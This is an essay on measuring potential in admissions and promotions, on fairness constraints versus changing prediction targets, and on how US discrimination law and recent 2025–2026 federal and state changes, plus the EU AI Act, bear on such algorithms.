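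There is little evidence that readers used context well. Briefly's *Why Did College Board End Best Admissions Product?*, a summary of an essay by the education professor Julie Park, mentions studies in which more information about applicants' circumstances raised low-income applicants' chances of admission. These studies suggest that readers responded to the information, but researchers would have to follow the admitted students, as Bleemer did in California, to find out whether readers gave it the right weight.

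The College Board announced in September 2025 that it was ending Landscape. Diverse: Issues In Higher Education's *College Board Ends Tool That Helped Colleges Find Disadvantaged Students* connects the decision to pressure from the Trump administration and legal scrutiny from opponents of affirmative action. Colleges can still assemble similar data themselves, but without a common format, their adjustments will be harder to compare.

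### Why later results do not settle the matter

Checking any of these measures requires comparing it with how people turn out. But a college sees college grades only for the applicants it admits, just as a lender sees repayments only from the people it lends to. Suppose 100 applicants have low test scores, and 20 of them also have outstanding essays. Of those 20, 80% would succeed, compared with 40% of the rest. If the college admits only the 20, then 80% of the low scorers in its records will have succeeded, though only 48% of all 100 would have. A model trained on those records without the essays would badly overestimate low scorers' chances of success.

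Bleemer avoided much of this problem by using national enrolment data and state wage records to follow applicants whether or not the university admitted them. Few colleges or employers can do that.

Benson and colleagues faced two versions of the problem. First, they could see later ratings only for employees who stayed. The men who left were more often poor performers, so this probably made the remaining men look better rather than creating the women's advantage. Second, they could see how someone managed a store only if the firm had promoted that person. They therefore looked at borderline employees, whom the chain would usually have passed over but was more likely to promote when it was promoting many people with the same job title at its other locations. Comparing the later performance of men and women promoted in these circumstances tests whether women had faced a higher bar.

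Women promoted on the borderline later received higher ratings than men promoted on the borderline (+0.034 against −0.018, relative to others in the same job and year). Benson and colleagues conclude that the firm would have gained by promoting more women at the margin. But the standard errors in the appendix are 0.027 and 0.021, so the difference is about one and a half times its own standard error and could be due to chance. The comparison across all employees is better evidence that the ratings are biased.

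Even complete records would be an unreliable measure of potential, because people still live in unequal conditions after they are selected. A student who works nights to pay the rent may get lower grades than an equally able classmate. If Bleemer's students had more such burdens than their richer classmates, their 75% graduation rate understates what they could have done under equal conditions. A measure used to select students can also predict their college results well because the same disadvantage lowers both.

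A reform in Colombia shows how hard it is to judge a new test. Riehl (2023) studied the national admission exam, which the authorities redesigned in 2000 to test "competencies" instead of "content" and so reduce the advantage of richer students. The gap between the top and bottom income quarters fell by half in mathematics and physics, but the new exam predicted first-year grades and graduation less well. The new exam may have measured ability less accurately, or the old one may have predicted college results partly by picking up family advantages that continued to help students at university. A college that wants to measure potential needs to know which explanation is right, and it cannot tell from the drop in predictive power alone.

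### Gaming, and choosing a target for its results

People also change their behaviour when a measure affects decisions about them. Jacobs and Wallach report that when school districts used test-based scores to decide teachers' jobs, schools manipulated the scores and teachers taught to the test. Using rank within a school avoids some of this, because inflating everybody's grades doesn't change the ranks. But a family could improve a child's rank by choosing a weaker school, and if scores were adjusted for neighbourhood, a family could gain by using an address in an area that the adjustment favours.

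Managers' ratings are easier to manipulate. Benson and colleagues simulated a policy that gave every woman with a top performance rating a potential rating one step higher, unless hers was already at the maximum. This eliminated the gender gap in promotions and slightly raised the expected performance of those promoted. They do not recommend the policy as it stands, because managers who knew about the adjustment could cancel it by lowering women's ratings in advance.

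The people who design the measure have even more freedom. Bleemer simulated different versions of the California policy. Guaranteeing places to the top 4% raised the number of students from underrepresented groups at the four campuses by about 3%, and a 9% rule would have raised it by almost 10%. Ranking students within each school by SAT score instead of grades would have roughly halved the effect of the 4% rule. All these rules reward students' achievement relative to their schoolmates, so a university could call any of them a measure of potential and pick the one whose results it liked.

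Manhattan Institute's *Why “Percent Plans” for University Admissions Aren’t a Colorblind Success* notes that Texas, California and Florida introduced percent plans after bans on affirmative action. If the plans were mainly meant to restore diversity, they did not work very well in California, where Bleemer (2023) found that top-percent policies raised enrolment from underrepresented minorities by less than 4%, compared with over 20% for the earlier affirmative action.

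A college can honestly want a more diverse class, but that isn't evidence that one measure of potential is more accurate than another. To reduce the temptation to choose a measure for the class it produces, the college could write down what it means by potential, and which later results would count against its measure, before it calculates whom each version would admit. Afterwards it should publish how students with the same measured potential performed in each group. If a measure fails this check, there may still be moral reasons to support it, but the college should then defend it for those reasons.

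### What a constraint has to assume instead

Supporters of post-hoc constraints can fairly say that the constraints avoid most of this trouble. The retailer could require equal promotion rates for men and women without first defining potential. It could keep using the flawed ratings to rank employees within each sex, since they do predict performance. In another of Benson and colleagues' simulations, the firm ignored both gender and potential ratings. The promotion gap fell from 1.7 to 0.6 percentage points, but the expected performance of those promoted also fell, so discarding a biased measure can reduce performance more than correcting it would.

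Demographic parity requires removing the whole gap in selection, either because the gap is bias or because the firm has decided to disregard it. The retailer's data suggest that its managers underrated women, but they do not show that equal promotion rates are exactly right. The best share of women among those promoted might be lower or higher than equal rates would produce. Equal true positive rates and equalized odds would still rely on the recorded outcome.

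Adjusting scores for circumstances requires the same judgement. If a college admits everyone whose adjusted score is above $T$, it admits an applicant from school $c$ when

$$s > T + \kappa\,(\bar s_c - \bar s).$$

Adding $\kappa$ points to an applicant's score for every point their school falls below the average is equivalent to setting a separate threshold for each school. With $\kappa = 0.5$, an applicant from a school 100 points below average needs 50 points less than one from an average school. The college selects the same people and has to defend the same $\kappa$ whether it calls this a better measure of potential or a post-hoc adjustment. To achieve something that separate thresholds cannot, a new measure has to change the order of applicants from the same school, as a better test might.

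A constraint can also help produce the missing evidence. The college with 80 places could set aside ten for applicants drawn at random from the 70 in group B without a recorded success, and give them the teaching that their schools did not. If 20 of the 70 have potential, there is about a 97% chance that at least one of the ten will do well, whereas none would if the grade records were right. One year could be enough to show that the records are wrong, but it would take several to estimate by how much. About seven of the ten would struggle, and ten able applicants from group A would lose their places. The college would also need to find something in the successful students' applications that set them apart, because otherwise it would have to choose from group B at random again the next year.

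## What discrimination law allows

An American college could almost certainly not reserve ten places for applicants from group B if A and B were racial groups. It probably could if B consisted of applicants from poorly funded schools, whatever their race, because American discrimination law covers race, sex, religion and some other characteristics, but generally not the quality of a person's school.

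The law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, even with good intentions. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of requiring employees to be able to lift 100 pounds. This requirement may exclude more women than men, and it is illegal unless the business needs it. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces disparate impact to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. Congress wrote it into Title VII, the federal statute on employment discrimination, in 1991.

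A hospital that ranks everyone by predicted cost applies the same rule to all its patients, so at most it risks a disparate-impact claim. If it kept that ranking but lowered the cut-off for Black patients, it would be treating patients differently by race and would need a much stronger justification, even though it only wanted to correct an error.

Which law applies depends on the organisation. The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause binds public bodies, and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies the same standard to organisations that take federal money, including most private colleges. Other statutes cover employers and lenders.

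### Why separate cut-offs are exposed

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on "employment related tests" or "use different cutoff scores" by race or sex, which is close to what the post-hoc method does. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, imagines a fire department that promotes captains on a written exam and a field test. Suppose the written exam predicts success well only for white candidates, and the field test only for the others. The department might want to give the written exam 75% of the weight for white candidates and 25% for everyone else, with the field test making up the rest. This would make its promotions more accurate, but it would be illegal. Courts have been more lenient about physical tests, and have let employers require 30 push-ups from men and 14 from women.

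Accuracy is generally a weak defence for treating groups differently. *Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020) cites *Craig v. Boren*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a higher minimum drinking age for men. Police had arrested 2% of men in the age group for drunk driving and 0.18% of women, but the Court thought this difference insufficient to justify the law. It also barred a pension plan from charging women more on the grounds that they live longer on average. These rulings are a problem for the economists who propose training one accurate model with group membership as an input. Their race-aware model ranked students better than the race-blind one, but a public university would still have to justify using race at all.

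In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out a promotion test for firefighters because the results would have led it to promote no Black candidates. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no "strong basis in evidence" for thinking that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. With a post-hoc constraint, somebody likewise sees that the finished scores favour one group and changes the decisions for that reason. But the Court left employers free to consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity.

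Colleges had more freedom until 2023. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), the Court struck down the University of Michigan's practice of awarding minority applicants 20 points on a 150-point scale, but it allowed the university's law school to weigh race flexibly among other factors. *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* ended that permission. The Court applied strict scrutiny, under which a racial preference is lawful only if it serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and found that the benefits of diversity did not meet this standard. In *Sargent v. School District of Philadelphia*, the appeals judge Hardiman (2026) notes that the Court had accepted only two other interests as compelling enough to justify using race: remedying specific past discrimination that broke the law, and preventing serious danger in prisons.

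A lower cut-off for one group is equivalent to bonus points for its members, so a separate threshold for each race is open to the same objection as Michigan's 20 points.

### Whether any adjustment could survive

Developers have proposed several ways around the problem, but Ho and Xiang are sceptical of them. One is to argue that race is only one of many features in a model, but Michigan also considered grades, test scores, personal statements and much else when it awarded its 20 points. Another is to use race during training and drop it afterwards. This looks more neutral, but Ho and Xiang cite research showing that it can still amount to treating groups differently, and that it often reduces accuracy without improving fairness. A third is to use proxies for race, such as names. This carries less risk under a literal reading of the law, but a court that saw the proxies as substitutes for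 race might still call the result affirmative action.

Post-processing with group labels performed best in Cruz and Hardt's benchmark, but it is probably the method a court would find easiest to rule unlawful.

In Ho and Xiang's summary, Bent argues that the most plausible justification in employment law is to treat the adjustment as a voluntary affirmative action plan. Courts have allowed such plans where the workforce shows a "manifest imbalance", if the plan is temporary and does not needlessly harm other employees. The adjustment could still fall under the 1991 ban, depending on whether the model's output counts as an "employment related test". A score for a written exam clearly does, but a ranking of CVs is harder to classify.

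Ho and Xiang base their own argument on government contracting. Courts have let some governments favour minority-owned firms, for example by accepting higher bids from them, when the government had helped to cause the disparity and the programme was no larger than the evidence justified. The evidence is usually a study comparing these firms' share of contracts with their share of qualified firms. Applied to an algorithm, this approach would tie the size of the correction to a measurable disparity. If Michigan found that its preference for alumni's children had put minority applicants at an average disadvantage of 20 points, it would have grounds for giving them 20 points.

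This would not help the college with 80 places, because other people ran the bad schools that hid the potential of group B. In *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978), Justice Powell rejected general "societal discrimination" as a reason for racial preferences in admissions. The retail chain would have a better argument, because its own managers underrated women's potential. Ho and Xiang accept that their approach would leave many biases uncorrected, and they warn that the case law could change. They wrote before the Harvard ruling, but the Court still counts remedying specific past discrimination among the few compelling interests it recognizes, so their approach remains available in principle.

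### Why a new target looks safer

An organisation that changes what its model is trained to predict avoids most of these difficulties, because it applies one model and one cut-off to everybody and acts at the design stage, where *Ricci* left employers more freedom.

Disparate-impact law can even push an organisation towards a better target. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes how employment claims have traditionally worked. The plaintiff first shows that a specific policy causes a significant statistical disparity. The employer can respond that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Baker Donelson's *Disparate Impact Liability Is Top of Mind* describes a similar rule for lenders, whose policies must be necessary for legitimate business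 interests and have no less discriminatory alternative.

The hospital study illustrates such an alternative. The model retrained on avoidable cost selected more Black patients and served the programme's purpose better. A plaintiff with comparable evidence about a hiring or lending model would have a strong case. A separate threshold for each race would probably not qualify as an alternative, because adopting it would risk a disparate treatment claim. The available alternatives are therefore mostly new targets, features and models.

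But the plaintiff has to identify the alternative. Someone who thinks first-year grades are a poor measure of potential cannot win by pointing to a better measure that nobody has built. The alternative must also serve the organisation's purpose, so the rule does little for a plaintiff who objects to the purpose itself.

### Can a neutral target be unlawful?

An organisation might choose a new target because it measures the outcome better, or because it selects more people of a particular race. The law distinguishes between these reasons, at least for public bodies. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), the Supreme Court held that unequal effects alone do not make a neutral policy unconstitutional, and that the challenger must prove a discriminatory purpose. Under a later ruling, the decision-maker must have acted at least partly "because of" the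 effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it.

Recent cases concern selective public schools, whose policies resemble the percent plans used as a proxy for potential. A high school in Fairfax County, Virginia, began reserving seats for pupils from each middle school, and offers to Asian American pupils fell. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), the region's federal appeals court (the Fourth Circuit) upheld the policy. It compared each group's success with its share of applicants and found that Asian Americans still did better than other groups. It reasoned that comparing the new figures with the previous year's would turn the old figures into a permanent quota.

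Hardiman's opinion in the Philadelphia case rejected this reasoning, and appeals courts now disagree about what challengers have to show.

| Appeals court | Policy | Proof of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Circuit, 2023 | Fairfax County allocated seats to each middle school | The group did worse than its share of applicants |
| First Circuit, 2023 | Boston gave priority to certain zip codes | The group became underrepresented |
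| Second Circuit, 2024 | New York reserved more seats for pupils from poorer communities | The policy harmed at least one individual because of race |
| Third Circuit, 2026 | Philadelphia automatically admitted qualified pupils from six zip codes | Either a significant fall from earlier years or harm to an individual |

In the Philadelphia case, evidence of the school district's motives put a neutral rule at legal risk. One official said her office had picked the six zip codes only because they sent the fewest pupils to the four most selective schools. But the district had also announced a goal of raising the Black and Hispanic share of qualified pupils from 33.8% to at least 52%, and its chief of equity testified that race was always part of the conversation. Hardiman held that this evidence could support a finding of discriminatory purpose and sent the case back for trial. The lower court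 had examined how the district chose the zip codes but had not looked closely enough at why it wanted a preference.

The same reasoning could apply to a training target, though none of these cases involved one. Suppose two public hospitals stop predicting cost. The first switches to predicting chronic conditions because its records show that cost understates some patients' illness. The second searches for the mixture of targets that selects the most Black patients, as Watson-Daniels and colleagues did in their experiment. The mixture they found was almost entirely chronic conditions, so the two hospitals could end up with nearly the same model. Only the second would have created evidence that it acted because of race. It could still win by proving that it would have made the same choice for medical reasons alone.

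Percent plans raise a similar question. Ho and Xiang quote the Supreme Court's 2016 remark that the purpose of the Texas top 10% rule was "to boost minority enrollment". Nobody had challenged the rule in that case, so the Court did not decide whether this purpose made it unlawful.

### The case now before the Supreme Court

On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland, and consider how challengers must prove harm. Pupils qualify for a lottery through a standardised test, and those at richer schools need higher scores (ABC News, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, 2026). Roper, Kieser and colleagues, who represent the parents challenging the policy, say in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that to qualify for the science programmes, pupils at the lowest-poverty schools had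 to reach the 93rd percentile in mathematics, while those at the highest-poverty schools had to reach the 60th.

A college that adjusted test scores for each applicant's school would be doing much the same thing. The parents argue that the county designed its policy to reduce the number of Asian American pupils, who are concentrated in the richer schools. The county calls the policy a "colorblind lottery".

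The Supreme Court has limited *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026) to the single question of whether challengers must show that their group suffered overall, relative to its share of applicants. The parents' brief is due on December 10 and the county's on January 19, 2027. PRRAC (2026), a civil rights group that supports such policies, notes that a lower court could uphold the county's rules even if the parents win. It also worries that the justices will go beyond the question. Hardiman counts three justices who have already expressed concern about how lower courts measure impact.

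If the parents won, an organisation's reasons would matter more. A public college that adopted a new measure of potential could no longer defend it simply by showing that no racial group fell below its share of applicants. A definition of potential that the college had written down in advance would be useful evidence of its reasons.

### Federal agencies retreat from disparate impact

The federal government has withdrawn much of its support for disparate-impact claims. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. The order directs agencies to eliminate such liability "to the maximum degree possible", Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement* reports. An executive order cannot rewrite a statute, but agencies can change their own regulations and decide which cases to bring.

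The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations on December 10, 2025. It took no public comments, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. The Department of the Interior (2026) made the same change in May 2026. According to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the housing department had proposed in January to drop its own rules. These changes will affect colleges and hospitals more than employers, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue to enforce Title VI's disparate impact regulations.

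In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised a rule that ends its use of disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that the rule was to take effect 90 days after publication. ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026) reports that it also limits special-purpose credit programmes, which lenders have used to offer loans to disadvantaged groups. The rule therefore reduces the pressure on lenders to find a better prediction target and narrows one of the few legal ways to favour a group openly.

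For employment, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded on June 9 that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. It objected that the guidelines make employers liable for unequal effects regardless of intent, which pressures them to base decisions on race. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, recalls Justice Scalia's prediction in *Ricci* of a "war between disparate impact and equal protection".

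The opinion would keep the three steps of a claim but make it much harder for plaintiffs to win. As Knappenberger reports, an employer would only have to show that its practice was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and the plaintiff's alternative would have to be equally effective. An employer could then keep a mediocre target as long as it made some business sense. According to National Law Review, the opinion also rejects the EEOC's guidelines on voluntary affirmative action plans, which makes Bent's proposed justification riskier.

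Employers still have to comply with the statute. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* stresses that the opinion binds only the EEOC. AGG's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* says that private claims remain available unless courts decide otherwise. However, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines on disparate impact for review.

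### States and the European Union

Some states are moving in the opposite direction. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* reports that New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rules in 2025. Massachusetts settled with a student lender that same year, partly over AI models that could have harmed Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. Since January 2026, Illinois law has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. California's employment discrimination rules have explicitly covered automated decision systems since October 2025. A national employer may therefore still need to look for less discriminatory models, whatever federal agencies do.

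European Union data protection rules generally prohibit organisations from processing data on race, religion or health, which prevents many of them from checking how a model treats racial groups. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and education, to process such data where it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

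A developer who wants to compare several targets by race and then retrain the model can meet these conditions more easily than an organisation using separate thresholds, which would need each applicant's race for every decision. The exception covers only the use of data, and EU equality law still governs whether an organisation may treat applicants differently. Most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and education.
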